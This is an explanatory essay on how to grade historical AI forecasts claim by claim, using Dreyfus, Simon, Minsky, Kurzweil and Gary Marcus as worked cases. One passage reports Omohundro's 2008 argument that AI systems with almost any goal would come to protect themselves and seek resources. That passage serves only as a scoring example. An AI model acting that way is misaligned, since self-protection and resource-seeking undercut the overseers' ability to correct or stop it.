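# Scoring Past AI Skeptics and Enthusiasts Claim by Claim

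## Four kinds of claim inside a prediction about AI

People have made public predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) since about 1950, and most of these predictions contain several statements. A forecaster may name a task, give a year, favour a method and call the work easy, all in one sentence. Scoring a prediction claim by claim means separating it into claims, which are statements that can each be judged true or false independently, and judging each one.

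Well-known forecasters tend to lean one way. A skeptic mostly claims publicly that AI will be harder, slower or more limited than others expect. The usual example is Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who attacked the field in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. An enthusiast mostly claims that AI will be easier, faster or more capable than others expect, as Herbert Simon did when he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967. These labels describe a person's general leaning and don't imply that any particular claim was right or wrong.

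### Judging people whole

People usually judge a past AI forecaster as a whole instead of claim by claim, but Dreyfus was right in some of his claims and wrong in others. Stager and Martinez, in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, describe a story now circulating on social media and in faculty meetings that he saw through AI in 1965, his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) refused to eat lunch with him, and history proved him right. They credit Dreyfus with seeing that much human understanding does not work by explicit rules, and that early success on clean, well-defined problems would not carry over smoothly to everyday life. But they also hold that he took the limits of 1965 for permanent ones, and they list chess, translation and pattern recognition among the things machines have since done. Dreyfus later denied having called such feats impossible,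 so part of the judgment depends on his exact wording.

"Simon was absurd" has the same defect. His date for chess was wrong by thirty years, but a computer did beat the champion.

Careful scholars do this too. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five famous cases in detail but still uses summary labels: "partial vindication" for Dreyfus, and "very wrong" for the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, the summer meeting that gave the field its name. The Dartmouth proposal contained at least two separable claims. Its organisers conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, and they expected a selected group to make a significant advance on problems such as language use within one summer. Armstrong and colleagues justified "very wrong" partly by noting that nobody had completed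 the tasks by 2014. That reason is much weaker now, at least for language, but the hope of quick progress in one summer still looks misplaced.

People also judge whole camps this way. The reactions to the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis listed in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) include a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis". Critics call language models "stochastic parrots" because, in their view, the models recombine text without understanding it. The title is a good joke, but people have used the phrase to make different claims about understanding, usefulness and reliability, and a proof bears on only some of them.

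Armstrong and colleagues point to the halo effect as a cause, in which people let a good or bad impression of someone in one respect affect their judgement in others. They suggest that a judge should ideally read a prediction without knowing who made it. Failing that, the judge can imagine that the same words came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, or the Unabomber, and see whether the verdict changes. Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician and AI researcher, encountered the effect when he wrote his rebuttal of Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He complained that people thought it a waste of time to correct Dreyfus's errors about chess programs, because Dreyfus had been right that attempts to translate Russian by computer had run into trouble.

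### One sentence, four claims

Suppose that someone said in 1960: "Within ten years hand-written rules will translate novels, and it will be easy." The sentence is invented, but its shape is common. It contains one claim of each kind:

- A possibility claim is a claim that machines can, or can never, do something, with no date. Here: a machine can translate novels.
- A timeline claim is a claim that something will or will not happen by a date. Here: it will happen by 1970.
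- A mechanism claim is a claim about which method will or will not produce a result. Here: rules that linguists write out by hand will do it.
- A difficulty claim is a claim about which tasks are hard for machines, and why. Here: translating novels is easy.

The timeline claim proved false when 1970 ended. The difficulty claim was also false, since usable machine translation took decades of work after 1960. So was the mechanism claim, because the systems that made translation useful learned from large collections of text instead of following rules that linguists wrote. The possibility claim is true if the test is a readable version of the story, but still debatable if the test is the standard of a good literary translator.

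Suppose an opponent replied in 1960, "It is far too hard, and no machine will ever do it." Under the lenient test, the opponent was right about difficulty and wrong about possibility. A reader who remembers only that the enthusiast was wrong about translation will credit the opponent with being right on both claims.

The four claims overlap, so a judge who scores them as independent can count one event twice. If a machine had translated novels by 1970, the timeline claim and the possibility claim would both have come true. The possibility claim can still come true decades after the timeline claim has failed. The whole prediction is false if any part of it is false, so it cannot be more probable than its least probable part. Four unrelated claims, each with an 80% chance of coming true, have only about a 41% chance of all coming true. Detailed predictions therefore tend to fail as wholes,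 even when the people making them know a good deal.

Armstrong and colleagues sort predictions into a different set of four types: timelines and outcomes, scenarios (if one thing happens, another follows), plans (if someone carries out a given project, it will succeed), and "issues and metastatements", which includes both problems with particular approaches and outright impossibility. This scheme suits the study of how people argue, but it is less useful for scoring because it puts "no AI without a new theory of knowledge" and "no AI ever" in the same group, although different evidence decides them. A plan, in the terms above, is mostly a mechanism claim with a condition attached, and the claim stays open if nobody carries out the plan.

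### What settles each kind

Resolving a claim means deciding, by a stated test, whether it came true. Timeline claims are the simplest to resolve because they have a deadline. A scorer can mark a "by 1967" claim true as soon as the event happens, or false if 1967 ends without it. The scorer can still record how far off a false claim was, because a forecaster who was off by two years knew more than one who was off by fifty.

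Possibility claims have no deadline. One success refutes a skeptic's "never" and confirms an enthusiast's "some day", but no number of failures conclusively settles either claim, because someone may succeed next year. These claims can therefore only be resolved in the enthusiast's favour, so any tally of undated claims will drift towards the enthusiasts, whether or not they had better judgement. A fair scorer lists unresolved claims of both kinds separately and counts them for neither side.

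Stager and Martinez describe Papert's distinction between Turing Barriers, absolute limits on what any finite machine can do, and Theory Barriers, which come from the present state of knowledge. The one exception is a problem that mathematicians have proved no algorithm can solve, for which "never" is settled. Almost no famous skeptical claim about AI has such a proof. Skeptics usually rely instead on what Papert called the Unthinkable Fallacy, calling a procedure impossible because they cannot think how anyone would carry it out. Enthusiasts make a matching error when they assume that success on an easy version of a problem guarantees success on the hard version.

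A possibility claim also needs a test that an event could meet. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with another for this sort of reason. He argued that if the common use of the words decided the matter, the answer would come from an opinion poll, which he called absurd. Some arguments can't be replaced with a testable question. The philosopher John Searle held that a program could behave exactly like a person who understands Chinese and still understand nothing, so no performance by a machine can count against his view. Armstrong and colleagues respond by extracting weaker predictions that can fail, for example that projects which credit simple symbol-shuffling programs with understanding will not succeed. The extracted claim is fair to score, as long as nobody presents it as Searle's main thesis.

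Claims about mechanism and difficulty need different evidence, because success alone is weak evidence for either. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, had 32 processors and evaluated 200 million positions a second, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. Anyone who had expected a champion program to come from imitating human thought was wrong about the method, even though a program did beat the champion.

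A claim about difficulty usually has two parts, a ranking of problems and a reason for it. The order in which the problems were solved is decent evidence for the ranking. Armstrong and colleagues note that the Dartmouth organisers relied on the human sense of what is hard, and saw no reason to think that parsing English would be much harder than the mathematics computers already did. Parsing English turned out to be much harder. Someone who said in 1955 that computers would master chess before ordinary language had the ranking right. To judge the reason, one has to look at what blocked the early systems and what removed the block. Elapsed time is weak evidence here, since a problem may stay unsolved because few people worked on it or because computers were slow.

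The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, illustrates all of this. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues used it as their example of a goal whose date nobody can predict, because reaching it takes insight as well as hard work. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A day later the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. Few predictions about AI get such a clear test. This one was in place before the proof, since Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the formal statement twenty months earlier in *Formalizing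 zeta and L-functions in Lean*.

The certificate establishes that the proof is correct, but not how Alpöge found it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The prediction "AI will never contribute to a proof of a great open problem" was wrong, but this event does not confirm the prediction "an AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis with no human guidance." Claims about why the problem was hard cannot be scored yet. Torres points out that the checks do not explain the proof and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's guide for human readers is a 265-page working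 draft that rests on thirteen unproved hypotheses.

The same case shows why every verdict needs a scoring date, the date on which someone judges the claim. On 12 August 2026, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude had made progress on a related problem but had not proved the hypothesis. The report was right that day, but a reader who took it to mean "AI can't do this" would have been wrong by the end of November.

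### How sure the forecaster was

Two people can make the same claim with very different confidence, and a score that ignores this treats a guess the same as a firm prediction. Calibration is the match between how sure people say they are and how often their claims come true. If about seven in ten of the claims a forecaster called seventy percent likely came true, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level; if only four in ten did, the forecaster was overconfident. The Brier score measures the gap between stated probabilities and outcomes.

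Famous predictions seldom come with percentages, so the hit rate, the share of resolved claims that came true, is often the only available measure. People can get a high hit rate by predicting safe things. Still, words such as "never" and "certainly" give some indication of confidence, and Armstrong and colleagues attribute most of Dreyfus's errors to taking sound observations to extremes. Confidence can also differ between claims, since someone can reasonably be nearly certain that machines can do something and have little idea when they will.

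### Dated outcomes

Forecasters in both camps keep returning to a handful of tasks. The chess milestone has an exact date, 11 May 1997 (HISTORY.com editors, 2009, *Deep Blue defeats Garry Kasparov in chess match*). Machines mastered other tasks gradually, so the date depends on the test used.

| Task | Date | What happened | What to watch when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 11 May 1997 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by two games to one with three draws | Says nothing in favour of human-like methods |
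| Go | March 2016 | AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol by four games to one | Lee was a great champion but not then the top-ranked player; AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, who was, in May 2017 |
| Machine translation | No single date; usable by 2014 | Armstrong and colleagues judged in 2014 that computers could translate most passages understandably | "Understandable" is a lower bar than a good translation of a novel |
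| Turing-test studies | 2025 | In a study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute tests against a real person | The model had instructions to play a persona; length, judges and instructions all affect the result |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | July 2025 | A Google DeepMind system scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold; OpenAI announced the same score | A claim about "a medal" came true a year before a claim about gold |
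| Driverless taxis | October 2020 | Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened rides with no human driver to the public in Phoenix, Arizona | A service in one area does not settle claims about driving anywhere |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November 2026 | Alpöge released a proof found with Claude; the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day | A mathematician guided the search |

The Olympiad entry depends on which result a forecaster named. *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on its silver-medal performance at the 2024 contest in November 2025, according to Lean's news page. That was four months after the gold, so a judge who went by publication dates would put the two results in the wrong order.

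Skeptics and enthusiasts are most likely to talk past each other about driverless taxis. An enthusiast who predicted that cars with no driver would carry paying passengers by the end of 2020 was narrowly right, but one who predicted that most people would ride in them by then was wrong. A skeptic who said in 2015 that no such service would ever open was also wrong, because one opened in Phoenix.

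## Collecting a person's statements and splitting them into claims

Arguments about past forecasts often come down to which of a person's sentences someone picked out to judge. A scorer can avoid many of these arguments by doing some work, in a fixed order, before giving any grades:

1. Fix the set of statements before looking up how any of them turned out.
2. Find each statement in its original wording, and read what surrounds it.
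3. Split compound sentences into claims that can come true or fail separately.
4. Write down any conditions, the date when the person made the claim, and the date by which it was supposed to come true.
5. Label each claim as a possibility, timeline, mechanism or difficulty claim.

### Choosing the statements

People remember the predictions that failed spectacularly, so a scorer who collects predictions from memory will make early forecasters look worse than they were. In a report for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the originals of many early forecasts. He concluded that excitement about AI did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how bold some of its best-known predictions were. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. About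 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The survey came at the end of the optimistic period, so it can't show what people believed in 1960, but these answers are more cautious than the quotations usually used to represent the period.

Forecasters who review their own record have the opposite temptation, and a list written in advance is the best protection against both. *Grading my 2024 AI predictions* grades a list that its author wrote in January 2024 and edited slightly in February. It sorts every prediction for that year into correct, incorrect or unclear, and it leaves the original text almost unchanged, with the comments kept separate.

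The scorer usually already knows how predictions made decades ago turned out, but can still select them by a rule that ignores outcomes, such as "every forecast for 2009 in this book". Armstrong and colleagues did roughly this with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist whose 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained forecasts for 2009. They split the forecasts into 172 statements and ignored his later work, because a correct 1999 prediction about 2009 is much more impressive than a clarification written in 2008. The number of predictions in a record depends on which statements the scorer includes and how finely they split them. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned used totals of 108 and 147.

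### Going back to the original words

Short quotations lose their context. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", and people often quote the line as a forecast of human-level AI. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, those where machines would outdo them by the least. His examples included handling rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. This economic claim doesn't cancel his bold technological claim, but together they make a different prediction from "machines will replace everybody by 1980".

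Sometimes the speaker denies having said the words. In the best-known case, Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a report for *Life* magazine, quoted Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would be a genius.

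Muehlhauser collects good reasons to doubt the quotation. Two historians of AI, Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, report that Minsky denied it and wrote a rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the line was "made up". Bert Raphael, a leader of the robot project that Darrach described, told McCorduck that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context, and that nobody had demonstrated anything for Darrach. The article also contains plain errors. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months with the right equipment, but according to Crevier it could barely manage straight corridors.

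None of this proves that Darrach invented the line. Minsky had a reputation to protect, and he had already been optimistic in 1967, when he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved", though a generation is much longer than three to eight years. He later recalled that his view around 1970 was closer to "four to four hundred years", but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that range dates from 1981. The sensible course is to list the 1970 line as disputed, count it for neither side, and score the 1967 sentence, which Minsky certainly wrote.

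Many people don't note whether the speaker denied a quote. *Marvin Minsky*, an entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed forecasts, lists his 1970 line with a predicted arrival date of 1978 and the status "closed", but doesn't mention his denial.

Hubert Dreyfus later denied that he had ever called AI's achievements impossible. His denial deserves different treatment from Minsky's, because Dreyfus disputed the meaning of words he had certainly published, not whether the words were his. Armstrong and colleagues gave Dreyfus's reinterpretation no weight. They judge only what a person wrote at the time, because people unconsciously edit their memories and recall having been right.

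Even careful copying introduces changes. Muehlhauser's transcription describes Minsky's machine as "able to educate itself", where Darrach printed "begin to educate itself". That slip is harmless, but a similar slip in a date or a word like "may" could change a claim's grade.

### Splitting, dating and labelling

In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that it would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", to develop "a really useful artificial brain", if anyone managed it in the next 100 years, which he thought more likely than not. His guess contains two claims, first that such a machine will probably exist by 2059, and second that, if it does, it will have arrived between about 1972 and 1989. Once 1989 passed without such a machine, the second claim could only be false, if one was built by 2059, or void, if none was. A scorer who leaves out the "if" would mark it false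 in both cases.

The date a prediction was made and the date it names both matter. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a chart of companies' self-driving car forecasts that shows both, with arrows for companies that later withdrew or postponed their forecasts. If a company predicts 2020 and then, in 2020, predicts 2025, it has made two predictions, and the second doesn't replace the first.

Words that show how strong a claim is, such as "could" and "would", need the same care. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would come to protect themselves and seek resources. Armstrong and colleagues separated the claim that such a system *could* behave this way from the claim that it very likely *would*. They found that his paper strongly supported the first claim but that the second needed further assumptions.

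The last step is to label each claim. The four kinds of claim are based on the evidence that would settle them, whereas the four types that Armstrong and colleagues use are based on the form of a statement. Armstrong and colleagues want to know how far to trust a prediction before its outcome is known, so they pair each type with the method behind it, such as extrapolating a trend or relying on an expert's judgement. A scorer works after the outcome and needs to know what to check.

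| Type in the 2014 scheme | Example | Kind of claim | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline or outcome | An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000 | Timeline | The version of the test and the deadline |
| Scenario | Mass unemployment will follow if anyone creates a cheap, easily copied AI as able as a human | Timeline, once it has a deadline | Whether anyone has built such an AI |
| Plan | Scanning a human brain and simulating the scan will produce AI | Mechanism | Whether anyone has carried out the plan |
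| Issue or metastatement | Nobody can build an AI without a new understanding of knowledge | Mechanism here; elsewhere difficulty or possibility | Exactly which methods the person ruled out |

### Finding claims in a philosophical argument

Some famous arguments, such as Searle's, seem to contain no prediction. In his 1980 Chinese Room paper, he imagined himself locked in a room, following written instructions for handling Chinese symbols so well that his answers matched a Chinese speaker's. He would still understand no Chinese, and he argued that neither would a computer running the same instructions.

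Armstrong and colleagues looked for claims in the arguments around the thought experiment and the intuitions behind it. Searle criticised the AI research of his day, which mostly relied on logic and hand-written symbols. He objected, for instance, to John McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs. SHRDLU, a program that obeyed commands about toy blocks, had symbols with labels such as "red" and "pick up", and one can read Searle as warning that a label doesn't give a program the concept. Armstrong and colleagues also imagined two teams racing to pass the Turing test, one writing ordinary programs and the other building with brain-like parts. If Searle is right, only the second team's machine might really understand, and they assumed that a machine without understanding would find it harder to fake. They ended up with three predictions:

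- Philosophical progress on the gap between handling symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI.
- Researchers who credit simple symbol-handling programs with understanding will not succeed by that approach.
- Other things being equal, a project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the functions of the mind.

They judged the first two predictions correct, citing the field's move away from hand-written symbols, and said it was too early to judge the third. Their evidence fits the second prediction much better than the first. Researchers did abandon the old approach, but that doesn't show that philosophy helped them, and the word "may" makes the first prediction almost impossible to prove wrong. Nobody can score the third without first deciding what would count as it coming true. Today's leading models are neural networks, which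 are loosely inspired by brain cells but run as software on digital chips, so either side could cite them as support.

Searle might well reject all three. Armstrong and colleagues accept that risk, but they warn against using extraction to weaken arguments we dislike or strengthen those we favour. They cite Schopenhauer's first tricks for winning a debate, which are to stretch the opponent's claim and narrow one's own. They look for the most reasonable version of the argument that could turn out false. For example, the philosopher John Lucas argued that AI is impossible because no machine could recognise the truth of a certain statement about itself, called a Gödel sentence. Armstrong and colleagues take from his argument only the modest prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs.

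### Marcus's seven predictions for 2024

On 10 March 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, posted seven short predictions for that year. In his review at the turn of the year, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, a model that OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released. He later asked Oliver Habryka, a programmer who runs an online forum for discussing AI, for a critique. Habryka gave him 3.25 out of 7, but said someone could reasonably argue for 4, or at a stretch 5.

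Habryka reversed each prediction, asked whether the original or the reversed version looked more correct in hindsight, and gave fractions of a point. Among the terms used here, GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model from 2023, a moat is a lasting advantage over competitors, and hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact.

| Prediction | Habryka's grade | Habryka's reason | Marcus's case |
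|---|---|---|---|
| "7-10 GPT-4 level models" | 0.35 | More than 20 models, from more than ten companies | Few existed at the time, and people were surprised to hear that there would be many |
| "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)" | 0 | Models that reason at length before answering were a massive advance | GPT-5 was the explicit yardstick, and it never came |
| "Price wars" | 1 | Companies kept undercutting one another | Agrees |
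| "Very little moat for anyone" | 0.8 | Mostly true, though the leading companies stayed the same | There was very little moat |
| "No robust solution to hallucinations" | 1 | Clearly true | Agrees |
| "Modest lasting corporate adoption" | 0 | Among the fastest adoptions of any technology in US history | Many companies tried AI, but a trial is not adoption |
| "Modest profits, split 7-10 ways" | 0.1 | Large profits across the industry, above all at the chipmaker Nvidia | Model companies made little, and most lost money |

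Marcus called the critique "incredibly uncharitable". His total and the critic's differ by 3.75 points, and 3.55 of those come from four predictions, about the number of models, a massive advance, adoption and profits. Each of these four combines at least two claims. The other three are also vague, since nobody defined a price war or a moat, but they account for only 0.2 points of the difference.

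The prediction about a massive advance shows the problem most clearly. One claim is that 2024 would bring no GPT-5, or only a disappointing one. That was true, and it was a risky prediction, since traders on a prediction market in January 2024 had put the chance of GPT-5 arriving before 2025 at 76%. Marcus had a fair complaint when he got no credit for it. The other claim is that there would be no massive advance of any kind, which doesn't follow from GPT-5 being absent or disappointing. A commenter on the critique also noted that a grade based only on GPT-5 would depend on which product OpenAI chose to give that name. Whether the reasoning models of late 2024 were "massive" is a matter of opinion, and it is also unclear whether a model that had only been announced, like o3, should count. One participant suggested the more testable claim that no system released in 2024 would use larger-scale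 training on text to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

Marcus's prediction of "7-10 GPT-4 level models" sets a minimum and a maximum. The minimum was right, but the maximum was wrong if one counts models and a close call if one counts the companies that make them. A pseudonymous poster, lhl, listed models from nine developers besides OpenAI, ten in total, and marked the prediction correct. Habryka's list, based on estimated training compute instead of performance, has eleven companies. Marcus would have avoided the dispute by writing "at least seven". The date of the prediction also matters, because Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, both on Habryka's list, had come out before 10 March.

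When Marcus scored himself on profits, he excluded hardware companies. The original line doesn't exclude them, but "split 7-10 ways" matches the number of models, which suggests that he meant the companies building them. On that reading, "modest profits" holds up, but "split 7-10 ways" doesn't, because by his own account most of these companies had lost money, which left little profit to split.

Ambiguous wording explains less of the dispute over adoption. "Modest lasting adoption" can mean adoption that is modest and lasts, or adoption that lasts only modestly, and Habryka conceded that Marcus had a better case on the second reading. But they also disagreed about the facts. Habryka saw companies everywhere rushing to build AI into their products, while Marcus saw trials that didn't pay off. Agreeing on a measure, such as the share of firms using AI in their regular operations, would have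 helped more than clearer wording.

Marcus's seven predictions are easy to label because all of them are timeline claims about 2024. The one about hallucinations is the easiest to mislabel, since a hurried reader could take it to mean that nobody will *ever* solve the problem. In the same review, Marcus wrote that AI will presumably overcome its weaknesses in factuality and reasoning someday. He also went over predictions outside the list, including one that 2024 would be the year of AI disillusionment, which he called overstated. His score of seven out of seven therefore covers only the core set he chose.

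Two scorers can also reach similar totals while disagreeing on individual claims. On the first four predictions, lhl gave a total of 2 points and Habryka gave 2.15. But lhl gave full marks for the number of models, while Habryka gave about a third. For price wars, lhl gave half a point and Habryka gave full marks.

### When splitting becomes an excuse

The main objection to this method is that a friendly scorer who knows the outcome can excuse almost anyone by splitting a failed prediction finely enough to find something true in it. The scorer could let an enthusiast whose deadline passed keep the claim that machines will do the task some day, and let a skeptic who said "never" keep the claim that the task was hard.

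Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, collected experts' forecasts about politics and economics for almost 20 years. In the basic method, described in *Expert Political Judgment*, each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, for example that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Because the outcomes were written down in advance, Tetlock could confront experts with their failures, and he found that they had several standard defences. Some said that the conditions for their forecast had never existed, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened. Others said they were "right but early" or "almost right". Experts who had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian pointed to the hardliners' coup of 1991, which they thought had nearly succeeded.

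In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock says that many American liberals feared President Reagan was driving the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change. Neither group foresaw Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, but almost everyone felt that events had proved them right. Conservatives, for instance, concluded that American pressure had forced the change.

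Tetlock says that any of these defences can be valid, and "right but early" is a fair description of Simon's forecast that a computer would become world chess champion. The warning sign is that experts who had been more confident beforehand relied on the defences more, and that those who strongly defended a failed forecast tended to keep their original confidence, while those who didn't lowered theirs. Experts also resisted "almost" arguments that events which fitted their theory had nearly gone the other way.

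Splitting can accommodate a valid defence without excusing everyone, provided that the scorer follows some rules:

- Split from the words alone. If two people who set aside the outcome split a sentence differently, the sentence is ambiguous, and the record should include both readings.
- Keep the failed claim. "Right but early" means a false timeline claim *and* a true possibility claim, and both go on the record.
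- Accept no new conditions. A shock or an exception counts only if the forecaster mentioned it beforehand.
- Leave out claims that were obvious at the time. Armstrong and colleagues told Kurzweil's graders to ask whether a prediction would have been useful to someone in 1999 planning their future.
- Treat a near miss as a miss, and record its size. Anyone who wants credit for "almost right" must also accept a deduction for "barely right".
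- Split both camps equally finely, and report whether each original sentence came true as a whole.
- Give each original sentence one point, to share among its parts, so that finer cutting can't create extra credit.

Marcus's seven predictions illustrate the last rule. Splitting the four compound lines into two claims each, worth half a point apiece, gives eleven claims. Four count as true because both Marcus and Habryka accept them: at least seven models, no successful GPT-5, price wars, and no robust solution to hallucinations. "Split 7-10 ways" counts as false, and the other six are disputed. Marcus would score 3 points if every disputed claim went against him and 6.5 if every one went his way. Habryka's total is near the bottom of that range, and the total Marcus gave himself is just above the top. Most of the gap comes from wording that only Marcus could have made precise, in March 2024.

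## Deciding whether each claim came true

Published success rates for Ray Kurzweil's predictions run from 7% to 94%. In January 2010 he told a blogger that 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 were right. By October he had recounted, and he claimed 127 out of 147 in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Nine volunteers graded 172 statements from his 1999 book for Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, and called 27% true and 15% weakly true. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for the book's 2019 forecasts, using the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, and only about 12% were rated true. Dan Luu, a software engineer, arrived at 7% in *Futurist predictions*, his review of famous futurists.

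These graders seldom disagreed about which devices existed in a given year. Nearly all of the difference comes from the rules they used.

| Grader | What they graded | What counted as true | Lateness allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | His own reading, plus "essentially correct" | A few years | 102 right (94%) |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | The same | A year or two more | 127 right (86%) |
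| Nine volunteers for Armstrong and colleagues | 172 statements for 2009 | What a reader in 1999 would have understood | Until 2011 | 27% true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false, 32% false, 11% unclassifiable |
| 34 volunteers for Armstrong, 2020 | 105 statements for 2019 | The grader's intuitive reading | None | 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false, 50% false, 10% undecided |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 items from a Wikipedia list | The whole sentence as written | None | 4 right (7%) |

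Luu's 7% and Kurzweil's 86% describe different sets of predictions, though people often compare them directly. Luu's 2026 post *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* does so too, describing the 7% as the accuracy on the same predictions that Kurzweil supposedly got 86% right. Kurzweil's 86% covers 147 predictions, all for 2009. Luu graded a Wikipedia list that an admirer of Kurzweil had cited in support of the 86%, and well over half of that list concerns 2019.

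### The test for "true"

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would typically have "at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", joined in a network. He rated his prediction essentially correct. He got near twelve by counting the printer and other devices on a person's desk. He expected new chips to raise the total because he counted each core of a multi-core processor as a separate computer. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil the results*, where readers discussed the volunteers' grades, objected that a multi-core processor is one computer and would have been one in 1990 too.

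He also predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and marked that correct. His evidence included music players clipped to blouses and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. For a prediction about displays that project images onto the eye, he argued that a few military and industrial systems were enough because he had never said how many people would use them.

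In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), the journalist John Rennie complained that Kurzweil insists on his exact wording when it helps him and calls critics too literal when it doesn't. Rennie's best example is a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. If he meant that small devices would take over many of a computer's jobs, that had already happened, since BlackBerrys and other smartphones were on sale before the talk. This suggests checking whether a reading makes the claim true on the day the person made it, since a claim read that way predicts nothing.

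Luu errs in the other direction. He treats a sentence joined by "and" as false if any part of it fails, so he rejects "personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books" even though he accepts the book-sized ones. The sentence did fail as a whole, but a reader would also want to know that one of the four sizes was right. Luu also marked several items false, or doubtfully false, because they didn't fit Kurzweil's overall vision, which is a stricter test than their wording requires.

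Armstrong's instructions to the first group of volunteers, in *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*, fall between these two. Graders had to ask how someone in 1999 would have imagined a future in which people "routinely" used mobile phones, and then check whether that future had arrived. They were not to give ambiguous sentences the benefit of the doubt. This seems the fairest rule for old predictions, because a forecast is meant for people at the time, and later events can't change how they would have understood it. But it relies heavily on each grader's imagination.

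Forecasters can avoid most of the trouble by writing the test themselves. Brooks, in *Predictions scorecard*, gave his 2018 forecasts dates in three forms: "by" a date, "no earlier than" a date, and "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050. The last form is a good model for other skeptics, because it turns a claim close to "never" into one that can come true. People with money at stake are even more careful. The terms of a *growth bet* (2026) between the philosopher William MacAskill and four opponents, among them the economist Ben Moll, specify the exact price index used to adjust the payment. They also cover the rebound after a recession, when an economy can grow fast for ordinary reasons.

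### How late is too late

Kurzweil defends his "essentially correct" grades by saying that he forecast by decade, and that his critics never accuse him of being a few years early. He says they claim he is wrong by decades or centuries, or that what he predicted will never happen. Armstrong partly agreed. He thought Kurzweil had forced many predictions into a ten-year format, so he let the first group of volunteers count any prediction that was true by 2011.

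In his version, Kurzweil gave himself credit too soon. In 2010 he counted twelve predictions as essentially correct because he expected them to come true within a year or two, so his grades depended on new forecasts. One disputed prediction was a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion calculations a second in 2009. The fastest machine in late 2010 managed roughly an eighth of that, and IBM planned to start up a 20-quadrillion machine in 2012. That would be three years late, too late even for Armstrong's grace period. The best verdict is "false, by about three years", which shows both that the forecast failed and by how much.

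Counting late predictions as correct explains little of Kurzweil's high score, though. Without the twelve late ones, he would still have 115 out of 147, or 78%. The volunteers allowed him two extra years and found 27% true, or 43% including the weakly true ones. Kurzweil and the volunteers divided the book into different numbers of statements, which makes the percentages harder to compare, but most of the gap must come from how they interpreted the wording.

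A grace period also has to apply to both camps. If an enthusiast's "by 2009" counts as correct for an event in 2011, then a skeptic's "not before 2030" should count as correct for an event in 2028. Few people who ask for leeway for one side have offered it to the other, and it is simpler to give neither side any.

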